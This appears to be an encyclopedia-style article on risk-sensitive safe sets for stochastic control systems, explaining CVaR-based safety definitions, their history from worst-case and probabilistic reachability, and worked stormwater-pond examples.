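# Risk-Sensitive Safe Sets: Defining and Computing Safety of Stochastic Systems by Tail Risk

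## Stochastic systems, safe sets and the average of the worst outcomes

In control theory, the mathematics of steering systems over time, a risk-sensitive safe set is a set of starting states from which a system's worst outcomes can be kept tolerable on average. A state belongs to the set if some way of operating the system keeps the average severity of the worst few per cent of outcomes at or below a chosen limit. For a pond that collects storm water, the limit might be half a foot of water over the rim, averaged over the worst 5% of storms.

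The average of the worst outcomes comes from finance, where it is called Conditional Value-at-Risk, or CVaR. *A Risk-Sensitive Finite-Time Reachability Approach for Safety of Stochastic Dynamic Systems* (Chapman, Lacotte and colleagues, 2019) uses it to define safe sets, with a stormwater pond as the example. *Risk-sensitive safety analysis using Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Chapman, Bonalli and colleagues, 2021) gives the definition a more general mathematical setting and adds an example about temperature. Engineers could already ask whether a pond can ever overflow, or how probable an overflow is. Asking how bad the worst outcomes are takes more mathematics, most of which can be explained with a single pond.

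### A pond with a valve

A stochastic system is one whose next state depends on the present state, the control that someone applies, and a random disturbance. In symbols, with t counting the time steps,

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), w(t)).

In the 2019 pond example, the state x is the water level in feet, the control u is the valve setting (0 for shut, 1 for open), and the disturbance w is the runoff from the surrounding land. The function f gives the new level as the old level plus the net volume of inflow during the step divided by the pond's surface area of 28,292 square feet. Water leaves through a round outlet at a height of 1 ft, but only when the valve is open and the water is above the outlet. Each step lasts five minutes, and a run lasts 48 steps, or four hours. The runoff takes one of ten values between 8.57 and 16.65 cubic feet per second. At the mean of 12.16, with the valve shut, the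 water rises by about 0.13 ft per step.

Chapman and colleagues assume that each step's runoff is independent of every other step's. In real rain, a heavy five minutes usually follows another heavy five minutes. Since 48 independent draws tend to average out, the assumption probably makes the model's worst storms milder than real ones. It does simplify the mathematics, because future water levels then depend on the past only through the present level.

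A policy is a rule that sets the control based on what the operator has observed so far. "Open the valve whenever the level passes 3 ft" is a policy. "Open the valve if the water has risen by a foot since the start" is also a policy, but it requires remembering the initial level. The 2019 definition allows any rule based on the history of states, and the 2021 definition also allows randomised rules. In this pond, even the lowest runoff exceeds what the outlet can carry, so the level never falls and the operator can do no better than leave the valve open throughout. Choosing a policy is harder when, for example, one pond drains into another.

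Once the starting state and policy are fixed, the system's trajectory, meaning its sequence of states from beginning to end, depends only on chance. Each pair of starting state and policy therefore has its own probability distribution over trajectories.

The constraint set K contains the states in which the system should remain. For the pond, K is every water level from 0 up to, but not including, 5 ft, where the pond overflows. A violation measure g scores each state by how far outside K it lies. The pond has g(x) = x − 5, so a level of 5.5 ft scores 0.5 and a level of 3 ft scores −2. The designer decides whether to allow negative scores. In the temperature example, where K runs from 20 to 21 °C, Chapman and colleagues use g(x) = max(x − 21, 20 − x), which is lowest at 20.5 °C and so favors temperatures near the middle of the range. For storm tanks they choose a g that never goes below zero,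 because a nearly full tank that does not spill is working as intended.

Finally, the maximum violation G is the largest value of g along one trajectory:

G = max over t of g(x(t)).

If the level goes 4.6, 5.1, 5.4, 5.2 ft, then G is 0.4. G is random because the trajectory is random. It measures only the peak, so a level half a foot over the rim gives the same G whether it lasts five minutes or three hours. G would therefore be the wrong cost function for some applications.

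### Sub-level sets and working backwards

Suppose J(x) is the lowest cost an operator can achieve from starting state x, with cost summarised as a single number. The sub-level set of J at r is the set of all x with J(x) ≤ r, like the land at or below the 200-metre line on a contour map. A risk-sensitive safe set is a sub-level set where J is the lowest achievable CVaR of G and r is the largest tail average the designer will accept.

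The main task is therefore to compute J. The standard tool is dynamic programming, which solves a decision problem backwards in time, step by step. The method is easiest to see with a plain expected cost. In a toy example, a pond has its rim at 5 ft and two time steps remain. In each step, rain adds 1 ft or 3 ft with equal probability, and an open valve removes 1 ft. The cost at each moment is the number of feet above the rim, and costs add up over time. Opening the valve is always optimal, so in each step the level either stays the same or rises by 2 ft.

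The calculation works backward from the final step. With no steps left, a level of 6 ft has a cost of 1, a level of 7 ft has a cost of 2, and levels up to 5 ft have no cost. With one step left, a level of 4 ft leads to 4 or 6 ft, for an expected cost of 0.5, and a level of 5 ft leads to 5 or 7 ft, for an expected cost of 1. A level of 6 ft already has a cost of 1 and leads to 6 or 8 ft, which adds an expected 2, for a total of 3. Levels of 3 ft or below have no cost. With two steps left, the calculation uses only these one-step values. From 2 ft the water goes to 2 or 4 ft, and the average of 0 and 0.5 is 0.25. From 3 ft it goes to 3 or 5 ft, giving 0.5, and from 4 ft it goes to 4 or 6 ft, giving 1.75. So in whole feet, the sub-level set at r = 0.5 consists of the starting levels 0, 1, 2 and 3.

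Written generally, for a cost c(x) at each step and N steps in all, the recursion is

J_N(x) = c(x), and J_t(x) = min over u of { c(x) + E[ J_{t+1}(f(x, u, w)) ] },

where E is the expected value over the random disturbance. The answer sought is J_0. The justification is Richard Bellman's principle of optimality, with which Boedecker and Diehl (2025), in *Dynamic Programming and Linear Quadratic Regulator*, begin their treatment: whatever state an optimal policy has reached, the rest of that policy must be optimal for a problem starting there. The savings are enormous. Ten runoff values over 48 steps make 10^48 possible storms, but on a grid of 66 water levels the recursion needs only some 63,000 small evaluations.

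This method works because the cost is a sum and is summarized by its mean. An average of averages is itself an average, so one number per water level can summarize everything that might still happen, however the water reached that level. The safe sets use a maximum instead of the sum and CVaR instead of the mean, and CVaR does not split up over time as easily.

The toy pond also suggests why the extra work is worthwhile. Starting from 3 ft, three of the four equally likely runs have no overflow and the fourth has 2 ft, so the expected cost is 0.5 even though no run overflows by half a foot.

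### Two ponds that overflow equally often

Suppose two ponds face 100 equally likely storms. Pond A overflows by 0.2 ft in five of the storms, by 1 ft in four, and by 6 ft in one. Pond B overflows by 0.2 ft in ten. Neither pond overflows in the other 90. Let Y be the peak overflow, or zero if there is none.

| | Pond A | Pond B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of overflow | 10% | 10% |
| Mean overflow | 0.11 ft | 0.02 ft |
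| VaR at α = 0.05 | 0.2 ft | 0.2 ft |
| CVaR at α = 0.05 | 2.0 ft | 0.2 ft |

Anyone who checks only the probability of overflow will rate the two ponds as equally safe. In *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty*, Rockafellar (2007) criticizes probability limits in general on these grounds, asking of the cases where a violation occurs, "is there merely inconvenience or a disaster?" The ponds' means differ, but both are tiny, and a designer who saw a mean of 0.11 ft would hardly guess that 6 ft was possible.

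Value-at-Risk (VaR) is the cost at which the worst α fraction of outcomes begins. Precisely, VaR at level α is the smallest y for which the probability of Y ≤ y is at least 1 − α. For pond A with α = 0.05, 95 of the 100 storms bring 0.2 ft or less, so VaR is 0.2 ft. For pond B, 90 storms bring nothing and the remaining ten bring 0.2 ft, so VaR is again 0.2 ft. Keeping VaR at or below some level is equivalent to keeping the probability of exceeding that level at or below α, and neither accounts for how far the worst outcomes exceed it. If pond A's worst storm brought 60 ft instead of 6 ft, its VaR would still be 0.2 ft.

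Conditional Value-at-Risk is the average cost over the worst α fraction. For pond A the worst five storms bring 6, 1, 1, 1 and 1 ft, a total of 10, so CVaR is 2.0. For pond B the worst five all bring 0.2 ft. (With the 60 ft storm, pond A's CVaR would rise to 12.8.)

Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, point out that VaR's insensitivity to the far tail can be an advantage over CVaR when that tail is poorly modeled, and that VaR estimates are statistically more stable. Pond A's CVaR shows the problem, because 60% of it comes from a one-in-a-hundred storm. If the 6 ft figure for that storm is a guess, the CVaR of 2.0 is largely a guess too.

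When a single value can have positive probability, the outcomes at or above VaR can make up more than the worst α fraction, and averaging all of them then understates CVaR. The two averages agree for a continuous distribution, but for pond A, averaging everything at or above VaR includes all ten overflows and gives 1.1 ft instead of 2.0. *Tail Risk Optimization with Discrete Distributions* (Oliveira, 2026) works through a case in which only part of the probability at one value belongs to the tail. A loss is 0 with probability 80%, 10 with probability 15% and 50 with probability 5%. The worst tenth consists of the whole 5% at 50 and 5 of the 15 percentage points at 10, so the CVaR is 30. Averaging everything at or above the VaR of 10 gives only 20.

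### The same number by two other routes

Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found a way to compute CVaR that avoids having to locate the tail beforehand:

CVaR_α(Y) = minimum over s of { s + E[max(Y − s, 0)] / α }.

For pond A with s = 0.2, four storms exceed s by 0.8 ft and one exceeds it by 5.8 ft, so the expected excess is (4 × 0.8 + 5.8)/100 = 0.09. Dividing by 0.05 gives 1.8, and adding 0.2 gives 2.0, the correct value. No other s gives a smaller result. For example, s = 0 gives 2.2, s = 1 also gives 2.0, and s = 2 gives 2.8.

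Raising s by a small amount adds that amount to the expression directly, and subtracts the same amount multiplied by the fraction of storms that exceed s and divided by α. The expression therefore falls while more than a fraction α of storms exceed s and rises once fewer than α do, so its minimum is at VaR, where the tail begins. In pond A, exactly 5% of storms exceed any s from 0.2 up to just below 1, so the expression is flat there and every value from 0.2 to 1 is a minimiser. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, prove that the minimisers always form a closed interval, which may be a single point.

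The formula is useful because it replaces a tail whose position depends on the decision with an ordinary expectation containing one extra number, s. Rockafellar and Uryasev show that minimising over the decision and s together gives the same result as minimising CVaR directly. They had portfolios of shares and bonds in mind, but the decision can also be a policy for a valve. Their 1999 paper assumes that no single loss value has positive probability, and *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* extends the theory to discrete losses like the ponds'.

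The other route goes through reweighting. Let an adversary change the probabilities of the storms, subject to two rules: the new probabilities must still sum to 1, and no storm may become more than 1/α times as likely as it was. CVaR is the highest expected cost that the adversary can reach,

CVaR_α(Y) = maximum over ξ of E[ξY], where 0 ≤ ξ ≤ 1/α and E[ξ] = 1.

Here ξ is the density of the reweighting, the factor that multiplies each storm's probability. At α = 0.05 the cap on ξ is 20, so a storm with probability 1% can go up to 20%. For pond A the adversary raises the probability of each of the five worst storms to 20% and sets the rest to zero, so the expected overflow becomes 0.2 × (6 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2.0.

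The value of α sets the strength of the adversary. At α = 1 the cap is 1, so the adversary can't reweight the storms and CVaR is just the mean, 0.11 ft for pond A. At α = 0.10, CVaR is 1.1 ft. At α = 0.01, the adversary can put all the weight on the single worst storm, and CVaR reaches 6 ft. Chapman and colleagues particularly value this range because designers can move from planning for the average to planning for the worst by changing only α.

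### Coherence

CVaR has competitors, and one argument for preferring it is axiomatic. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a sensible measure of risk should have, and called measures with all four coherent. In terms of ponds:

- Monotonicity: if one pond overflows at least as much as another in every storm, its risk is at least as high.
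- Subadditivity: the risk of two overflows added together is at most the sum of their separate risks.
- Translation equivariance: if every outcome gets worse by a fixed amount, the risk rises by exactly that amount.
- Positive homogeneity: multiplying every outcome by a positive factor, as in a change from feet to inches, multiplies the risk by the same factor.

VaR is not subadditive, so the VaR of a combined loss can exceed the sum of the separate VaRs. Suppose two ponds each overflow by 1 ft in three storms out of 100, and never in the same storm. At α = 0.05 each pond has a VaR of zero, because it does not overflow in the other 97 storms. But the combined overflow is 1 ft in six storms out of 100, so its VaR is 1 ft. The CVaR is 0.6 ft for each pond and 1 ft for the pair, which is less than the sum of 1.2 ft. Acerbi and Tasche give a similar example with two risky bonds. VaR can also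 fail to be subadditive when losses are continuous. Tasche gives an example of two independent losses with continuous, heavy-tailed distributions, each with a VaR of 98 at the worst 1%, whose sum has a VaR of about 203.

Acerbi and Tasche prove that CVaR is coherent for any distribution of losses, unlike the average of all losses at or above VaR. They also show that CVaR changes continuously with α, which is reassuring if a designer picked 5% because it is a round number. In pond A, lowering α from 0.05 to 0.049 raises VaR from 0.2 to 1 ft, but raises CVaR only from 2.00 to about 2.02 ft.

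The mean and the worst case also satisfy all four properties, so coherence is a reason to reject VaR but not to prefer CVaR to other coherent measures. The reason to choose CVaR is more practical, since α has a meaning that a designer can state and argue about. Chapman and colleagues also use two of the axioms, monotonicity and positive homogeneity, to derive bounds on the CVaR of G.

### Which way α runs

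CVaR is also called average value-at-risk, expected tail loss and, in banking, expected shortfall. Wang and Zitikis (2020) judged it the most important risk measure in banking practice at the time. Much of the finance literature counts gains rather than losses as positive, which reverses the signs.

The differences over α are more confusing. Chapman and colleagues let α be the fraction of worst outcomes, so a smaller α means more caution, and the figures for ponds A and B use this convention. Sarykalin and colleagues use α for the confidence level, the fraction of outcomes that lie below the tail, so their 0.95 corresponds to 0.05 in Chapman's notation. Rockafellar and Uryasev write β for the confidence level and use α for the quantity that appears as s in the minimisation formula. The terminology can also mislead, since the 2019 safe-set paper calls α the "confidence level" although it is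 the tail fraction, and calls the threshold r the "risk level".

Someone who takes a setting of α = 0.95 from a finance paper and uses it in the convention of the safe-set papers will average over the worst 95 storms instead of the worst five, and will report a CVaR for pond A of about 0.12 ft instead of 2.0 ft. The quickest way to tell which convention a paper uses is to look at the factor in front of the expectation in the minimisation formula, which is 1/α if α is a tail fraction and 1/(1 − α) if it is a confidence level.

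## Safety as a guarantee or as a probability, 1971 to 2018

Control theorists first defined safe sets without using probabilities. In *On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes*, Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971) asked from which starting states a controller can guarantee that a system's whole trajectory stays within a specified region, when the disturbance is known only to lie in a bounded set. They suggested uses such as chemical plants and spacecraft re-entry, where an engineer may know the limits of a disturbance but not how likely each value is.

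### Nature as an opponent

A guarantee against every possible disturbance must hold even if an opponent always picks the worst one. Bertsekas and Rhodes therefore treat the problem as a game in which the controller and "Nature" take turns. The controller chooses a control, "Nature" chooses a disturbance knowing that control, and the controller sees the new state before choosing again.

They solve the game backwards. At the final time, the safe states are the states in K. One step earlier, a state is safe if it lies in K and some control leads into K whatever Nature does. Two steps before the end, the control must lead into the smaller set just found, and so on back to the start. The result is exact, since Nature can force the trajectory out of K at some point from any state outside the computed set.

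Exact sets are hard to store. Bertsekas and Rhodes can compute them for linear systems when all the sets involved have only flat faces. For other cases, they fit an ellipsoid inside the true set at each step. This inner approximation leaves out some safe states, but the guarantee still holds for every state in the ellipsoid.

### How far outside

Membership in K is a yes-or-no matter, so these sets contain no information about the size of a violation. The violation measure g supplies it. A state is safe if it is in K *and*, for *some* control and *every* disturbance, the next state is safe. Replacing "and" with a maximum, "some" with a minimum and "every" with another maximum gives

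V_N(x) = g(x), and V_k(x) = max{ g(x), min over u of max over w of V_{k+1}(f(x, u, w)) }.

V_0(x) is the maximum violation starting from x under the best control and the worst disturbance. If g is negative inside K and zero or more outside, as for the pond, the worst-case safe set consists of the states with V_0(x) < 0. A designer who accepts half a foot of overflow would use the states with V_0(x) ≤ 0.5 instead.

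Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is the continuous-time version of this calculation. Time t runs from a negative starting value up to 0, f now gives the rate at which the state changes, and the recursion becomes a partial differential equation:

∂V/∂t + max{ 0, min over u of max over w of ∇V · f(x, u, w) } = 0, with V(x, 0) = g(x).

The term ∇V · f is the rate at which V changes as the state moves. Taking its maximum with 0 ensures that leaving K still counts as a violation if the trajectory later returns. In *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*, Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005) get the same effect in their proof by letting the adversary freeze the system at any moment. Otherwise, an aircraft that passed through another plane would be classified as safe if the two were apart at the final time.

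Collision avoidance is their main example. Two aircraft count as colliding when they come within five miles of each other, and the computed danger zone stretches many miles ahead of an aircraft but hardly at all behind it. (Mitchell and colleagues use the opposite sign for g, so in their paper negative values mark the unsafe states.)

The method has two drawbacks. First, computing time grows exponentially with the number of state variables, because the method uses a grid over the state space. In 2005, Mitchell and colleagues could work interactively with up to three variables, while four or five were slow but feasible. Second, the adversary can change the disturbance abruptly at every instant, which they concede may be far too pessimistic a model of an uncertain quantity that is constant or changes slowly.

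The theory is still developing. Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues (2026), in *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, unify five standard tasks, including avoiding an obstacle and reaching a target, in one equation. Some of the safety filters that override a controller near the edge of a safe set use Hamilton-Jacobi reachability.

Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues (2026) corrected the 2005 theorem in *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*. They show that, for each state and control, the velocities the disturbance can produce must form a convex set, meaning that the set includes every velocity on the line between any two of its members. In their counterexample, a vehicle approaches a single-point obstacle while a sideways wind blows at full strength either to the left or to the right. According to the original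 theorem, the wind can force a collision from certain starting points. But the wind can't blow at zero strength, so it can't hold the vehicle exactly on course for the obstacle, and the controller can always narrowly avoid it. The error affects only states exactly on the boundary, and Hirsch and colleagues don't think practitioners need to worry about it.

### The chance of staying inside

The more practical objection is that natural disturbances are not chosen to do the most harm. Chapman and colleagues wrote in 2019 that "Most storms do not cause major floods." If there are enough rainfall records to estimate probabilities, a designer can ask for a high probability of staying in K instead of certainty.

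In 2008 Abate, Prandini and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Reachability and Safety for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, defined the maximal probabilistic safe set. For a tolerated failure probability ε, it contains every starting state from which the best achievable probability of staying in K throughout is at least 1 − ε. To compute it they use an indicator function, 1_K(x), which equals 1 if x is in K and 0 if not. Multiplying the indicators along a trajectory gives 1 if it never leaves K and 0 otherwise, so the expected value of the product is the probability of staying. The backward recursion is

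V_N(x) = 1_K(x), and V_k(x) = 1_K(x) · max over u of E[ V_{k+1}(f(x, u, w)) ].

V_0(x) is then the highest achievable probability of staying in K. If the maximum over u does not exist, a supremum (the least upper bound) replaces it, and perhaps no policy attains it. With finitely many controls, a best policy always exists.

Abate and colleagues also give a second version, which is more relevant to the later tail-risk definition. They write the probability of *leaving* K as the expected maximum, over time, of an indicator that equals 1 outside K and 0 inside. This probability and the one in the first version always add up to 1. The controller does not need to keep track of the past, because the maximum is 0 until the trajectory leaves K and 1 from then on. With a graded g in place of the indicator, it would have to track the worst violation so far, which might be a tenth of a foot or 3 ft.

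The worked example from Abate and colleagues has two rooms and a heating system that can heat only one room at a time. It is 6 °C outside, and both rooms should stay between 17.5 and 22 °C for 600 minutes, in ten-minute steps. A command to switch modes works 80% of the time, leaves the mode unchanged 10% of the time, and triggers the wrong mode 10% of the time. The temperatures are also subject to unbounded Gaussian noise, so in principle a single step could push a room to any temperature, and no starting state is safe in the worst-case sense. Yet they find usable sets for safety levels from 50% to 97%, which shrink towards the middle of the temperature range as the required probability rises.

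Staying in K is often only part of the job. A delivery robot, for example, has to arrive as well as avoid people. Summers and Lygeros (2010), in *Verification of discrete time stochastic hybrid systems*, extended the method to such reach-avoid problems, in which the system must enter a target set while remaining in a safe one until then. Držajić, Kariotoglou and colleagues, in *Semidefinite Programming for Stochastic Reach-Avoid*, write the recursion, with T for the target and K for the safe set, essentially as

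V_N(x) = 1_T(x), and V_k(x) = max over u of { 1_T(x) + 1_{K∖T}(x) · E[ V_{k+1}(f(x, u, w)) ] }.

A state in the target has value 1, a state in K but outside the target has a value equal to its probability of reaching the target, and any other state has value 0. *A stochastic games framework for verification and control* combines probabilities with an adversary and computes the highest probability of success in the worst case.

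### One pond under both definitions

A small example shows how much the two definitions can differ. A pond has its rim at 5 ft, and its water level x is measured in whole feet over two time steps. K contains the levels 0 to 4, and g(x) = x − 5. In each step it rains 1 ft with probability 89%, 2 ft with probability 10%, and 6 ft (a cloudburst) with probability 1%. An open valve removes 1 ft per step. Leaving it open is always best, so in each step the level stays the same or rises by 1 ft or 5 ft.

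If the designer leaves the cloudburst off the list of possible disturbances, the worst case is a rise of 1 ft in each step, so V_0(x) = x + 2 − 5 = x − 3, and the worst-case safe set is {0, 1, 2}. If the cloudburst is on the list, the worst case is a rise of 5 ft in each of the two steps, so V_0(x) = x + 5. Even an empty pond can end up 5 ft over the rim, so the safe set is empty.

With one step left, the probability of staying safe is 0.99 from levels 0 to 3, where only a cloudburst is unsafe, and 0.89 from level 4, where only the lightest rain is safe. With two steps left, the probability from levels 0 to 2 is 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801. From level 3 the water stays at 3 or rises to 4, so the probability is 0.89 × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0.89 = 0.9701. From level 4 the rain must be the lightest both times, so the probability is 0.89 × 0.89 = 0.7921.

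| Starting level (ft) | Worst violation, no cloudburst (ft) | Worst violation, 6 ft cloudburst (ft) | Worst violation, 16 ft cloudburst (ft) | Probability of staying in K, with either cloudburst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 5 | 25 | 98.0% |
| 1 | −2 | 6 | 26 | 98.0% |
| 2 | −1 | 7 | 27 | 98.0% |
| 3 | 0 | 8 | 28 | 97.0% |
| 4 | 1 | 9 | 29 | 79.2% |

If the designer accepts a 5% chance of failure, the probabilistic safe set is {0, 1, 2, 3}. The set stays the same if the cloudburst brings 16 ft of rain instead of 6 ft, because any cloudburst takes the water out of K and the recursion uses only that fact. The worst-case values do reflect the extra 10 ft, but they would be the same if the cloudburst had a probability of one in a million instead of one in a hundred.

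The worst-case set also depends heavily on which disturbances the designer counts as possible before calculating it, and its guarantee covers only those disturbances. The choice may be easy for a machine part with a physical limit, but rainfall has no obvious maximum, so the designer must choose a cutoff. In this example, adding a single disturbance to the list reduces the number of safe levels from three to none.

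### Staying inside forever

Much of the later work on probabilistic safe sets concerns computation. For nonlinear systems, the recursion usually has no closed-form solution, so researchers approximate it with grids, semidefinite programs (a type of convex optimization) or other methods, as *Probabilistic Reachability and Invariance Computation of Stochastic Systems using Linear Programming* (2022) explains. Other work removes the time limit. Bertsekas (1972) had already done this for the worst-case problem in *Infinite-Time Reachability of State-Space Regions by Using Feedback Control*, and Omidi, Petrik and colleagues (2025) do it for the probabilistic problem in *Probabilistic Safety Guarantee for Stochastic Control Systems Using Average Reward MDPs*. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a stochastic system with a reward or cost attached to each step.

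In Omidi and colleagues' method, the system earns a reward of 1 for each step spent in K. If it ever leaves, it stays in the forbidden state forever and earns nothing more. A run that never leaves has a long-run average reward of 1, while a run that leaves at any time has an average of 0, so the expected long-run average equals the probability of staying in K forever. Omidi and colleagues find the highest value of this average for every state at once with a linear program, a standard optimization problem with a linear objective and constraints. Earlier work by Akametalu and colleagues used a discount factor, which gives later steps less weight, to make the calculation converge, but this also changed the size of the safe set. The average-reward method doesn't need a discount factor.

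Omidi and colleagues tested the method on two standard systems: a double integrator, which is a mass that a force pushes along a line, and an inverted pendulum, which tips over unless the controller balances it. When they lowered the required probability from 100% to about 40%, the pendulum's safe set nearly doubled, while the double integrator's barely grew. As the number of states increased, the linear program's running time grew much more slowly than that of value iteration (repeated dynamic-programming updates), which they used for the discounted method.

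But over an infinite horizon, the probabilistic definition has part of the same problem as the worst-case one. In the toy pond, every level has at least a 1% chance of overflowing at each step. The probability of staying in K is therefore at most 62% over 48 steps and zero over an infinite time, so the probabilistic safe set is empty for any required probability above zero. More generally, Omidi and colleagues prove that a finite system can stay in K forever only by reaching a core of states from which staying is certain. Their two test systems can have such a core because they cut off the Gaussian noise at fixed limits. With the full Gaussian noise, a shock large enough to push the system out of K would eventually occur.

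They estimate the model by simulating 100 random disturbances for each combination of state and control and counting where the system goes. A disturbance with a probability of one in a thousand would be missing from about nine in ten of these sets of 100. This may do little harm with the truncated noise in their tests, but for storms it could leave out the events that a safety analysis is meant to catch.

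### Weighting severity with an exponential

Control theory did have a way to give severe outcomes extra weight, and it is almost as old as the worst-case safe set. In 1972 Howard and Matheson studied decision problems with finitely many states in which an exponential function magnifies large costs before averaging. Jacobson carried the idea over to linear control systems in 1973, and Whittle was among those who developed it further. For a random cost Y and a positive parameter λ, the criterion is

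R_λ(Y) = (1/λ) · log E[ e^{λY} ].

The exponential makes large costs count for much more than small ones, and the logarithm brings the result back to the units of Y. (Chapman and colleagues, who review this history in their 2021 paper, use a parameter θ equal to −2λ, so that a negative θ means caution.) For small λ the criterion is approximately

R_λ(Y) ≈ E[Y] + (λ/2) · Var(Y),

the mean plus a penalty on the variance. As λ approaches zero, only the mean remains.

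The criterion suits dynamic programming well because the exponential of a sum of costs over time is a product of exponentials, one for each step. The recursion can handle these one at a time without extra memory, but CVaR does not split up by step in this way.

λ is hard to choose. Pond A from the earlier comparison, with its one-in-a-hundred overflow of 6 ft, has a mean overflow of 0.11 ft. The criterion gives 0.13 ft with λ = 0.1 per foot, 1.63 ft with λ = 1, and 3.70 ft with λ = 2. No property of a flood basin determines which λ is right. The mean-variance formula doesn't help much either. At λ = 1 it gives 0.30 ft instead of 1.63 ft, because the variance captures too little of the extreme storm's effect. The formula works only when λ is so small that the extreme storm has little effect on the result.

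λ also has to change with the units, because the criterion lacks positive homogeneity, one of the four coherence properties. A designer who keeps λ = 0.1 but measures the overflow in inches rather than feet gets 26.7 inches, or 2.2 ft, instead of 0.13 ft. The α in CVaR is a fraction, so it doesn't need to change with the units.

A large λ can also make the criterion useless. If the cost is the square of a Gaussian disturbance with variance 1, then E[e^{λY}] is infinite for every λ of 0.5 or more. In linear systems with quadratic costs and Gaussian noise, too large a λ can therefore make the cost of every action infinite, so that the controller can't choose between them, a failure known as "neurotic breakdown". This can't happen to a pond whose overflow has a fixed maximum, but as λ grows, the criterion still approaches the worst case and depends less and less on the probability of the worst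 storm.

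## The first safe sets defined by tail risk, 2018 and 2019

In *Safety-Aware Optimal Control of Stochastic Systems Using Conditional Value-at-Risk*, Samuelson and Yang (2018) mainly sought a controller that minimises an ordinary expected cost, such as the cost of running a warehouse, while limiting how far the system strays from a safe region. They called the set of starting states from which such a controller exists a "useful byproduct". A year later, Chapman and colleagues made the safe set itself the goal and applied CVaR in a different place.

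### A limit at every step

Samuelson and Yang measure a violation by the distance from the state to the nearest point of the safe region K, which is zero for states inside K. At every time t, the CVaR of the distance one step ahead must not exceed a limit δ:

CVaR_α( dist(x(t+1), K), given everything up to time t ) ≤ δ.

Their risk-constrained safe set contains each starting state from which some policy meets this limit at every step. (They use α for the confidence level, so their 0.90 is 0.10 in the convention used here.)

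Conditioning on everything up to time t lets the problem split into single steps, so dynamic programming works on the ordinary state. It also means that the limit must hold after every possible history, including unlucky ones. In Samuelson and Yang's example, a warehouse should hold between 0 and 100 units of stock and can order at most 32 units per step, while demand averages 20. The largest demand in their sample exceeds 32, so stock can fall even if the controller orders the maximum. The lowest acceptable stock is therefore higher when more steps remain. A smaller δ shrinks the set of acceptable starting stocks and raises the expected cost.

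Limiting risk at each step gives a weaker guarantee for the whole run. Samuelson and Yang prove that, from any state in their set, some policy keeps the system within δ of K for all T steps with probability at least (1 − α)^T. At α = 0.05, this lower bound is 95% for one step, 60% for ten and 8.5% for 48. The true probability may be much higher, but the definition doesn't guarantee that.

### A limit on the whole trajectory

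Chapman and colleagues apply CVaR once, to the maximum violation G over the whole trajectory. The risk-sensitive safe set is

S(α, r) = { x : J_α(x) ≤ r }, where J_α(x) = min over policies of CVaR_α(G) when the system starts at x.

The 2019 paper assumes finitely many controls and disturbances, so some policy always attains the minimum. The 2021 paper allows infinitely many and uses an infimum, so a state can belong to the set even if no policy reaches r, as long as policies come arbitrarily close to it.

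To see how the two approaches differ, suppose a trajectory has ten steps and exactly one of them, chosen at random, has a violation of size 1. Take α = 0.5. Seen from the start, each step has a 10% chance of a violation, so its CVaR, the average over the worst half of its outcomes, is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. But every trajectory contains a violation, so G is always 1, and so is its CVaR. Every step therefore meets a limit of 0.5, but the CVaR of G exceeds it.

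This example isn't quite fair to Samuelson and Yang, because their CVaR takes the history into account. After eight steps without a violation, the violation must come in one of the last two, so the CVaR for the next step is 1, which would exceed their limit. If each step instead has an independent 10% chance of a violation, the history doesn't affect the next step's risk, and the CVaR stays at 0.2. The chance of at least one violation in ten steps is 65%, which is more than half, so the CVaR of G is still 1.

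The limit on the whole trajectory can also be more lenient than the step-by-step limit. Suppose that a pond's outlet has a 1% chance of blocking in the first step, that a blocked outlet always causes a 3 ft overflow in the second, and that the pond never overflows otherwise. If no overflow counts as zero, the CVaR of G at α = 0.05 is 0.01 × 3/0.05 = 0.6 ft, which is within a limit of 1 ft. The pond fails the step-by-step limit, because once the outlet has blocked, the CVaR for the next step is 3 ft. So neither kind of set always contains the other.

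For floods, the trajectory version seems closer to what a designer wants to know, which is how severe the bad storms are, but it is harder to compute.

### Tightening α and r

The set shrinks, or at least never grows, when α or r falls. Take α₂ ≤ α₁ and r₂ ≤ r₁, and let x be in S(α₂, r₂). In the reweighting picture, the adversary at level α₂ may multiply probabilities by up to 1/α₂, which is at least as much as 1/α₁, so it can do everything that the adversary at α₁ can do. For every policy, then, CVaR at α₁ is at most CVaR at α₂. Minimising over policies preserves the inequality, which gives

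J_α₁(x) ≤ J_α₂(x) ≤ r₂ ≤ r₁,

so x is also in S(α₁, r₁).

The toy pond from the comparison of worst-case and probabilistic sets shows the effect. In each of its two steps, the level stays the same with probability 89%, rises 1 ft with probability 10%, or rises 5 ft in a cloudburst with probability 1%. G is the starting level plus the total rise, minus the rim height of 5 ft. The CVaR of the total rise is 0.30 ft at α = 1, 1.92 ft at α = 0.10, 2.84 ft at α = 0.05 and 5.25 ft at α = 0.01. CVaR is translation equivariant, so J_α(x) is x − 5 plus the CVaR of the total rise at α. The table lists the starting levels, in whole feet, that belong to each set.

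| α | r = 0 | r = 0.5 ft | r = 1 ft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 4 | 0 to 5 | 0 to 5 |
| 0.10 | 0 to 3 | 0 to 3 | 0 to 4 |
| 0.05 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 3 |
| 0.01 | none | 0 | 0 |

Two of the sets include a level of 5 ft, which is outside K. This is possible because the designer accepts some violation when r is positive, so a start just outside K may fit within the allowance.

The safe set now depends on the size of the cloudburst. If the cloudburst brings 16 ft of rain instead of 6 ft, the CVaR of the rise at α = 0.05 increases from 2.84 to 6.84 ft, and the set for r = 0.5 becomes empty. The probabilistic safe set for a 5% chance of failure contained the levels 0 to 3 in both cases.

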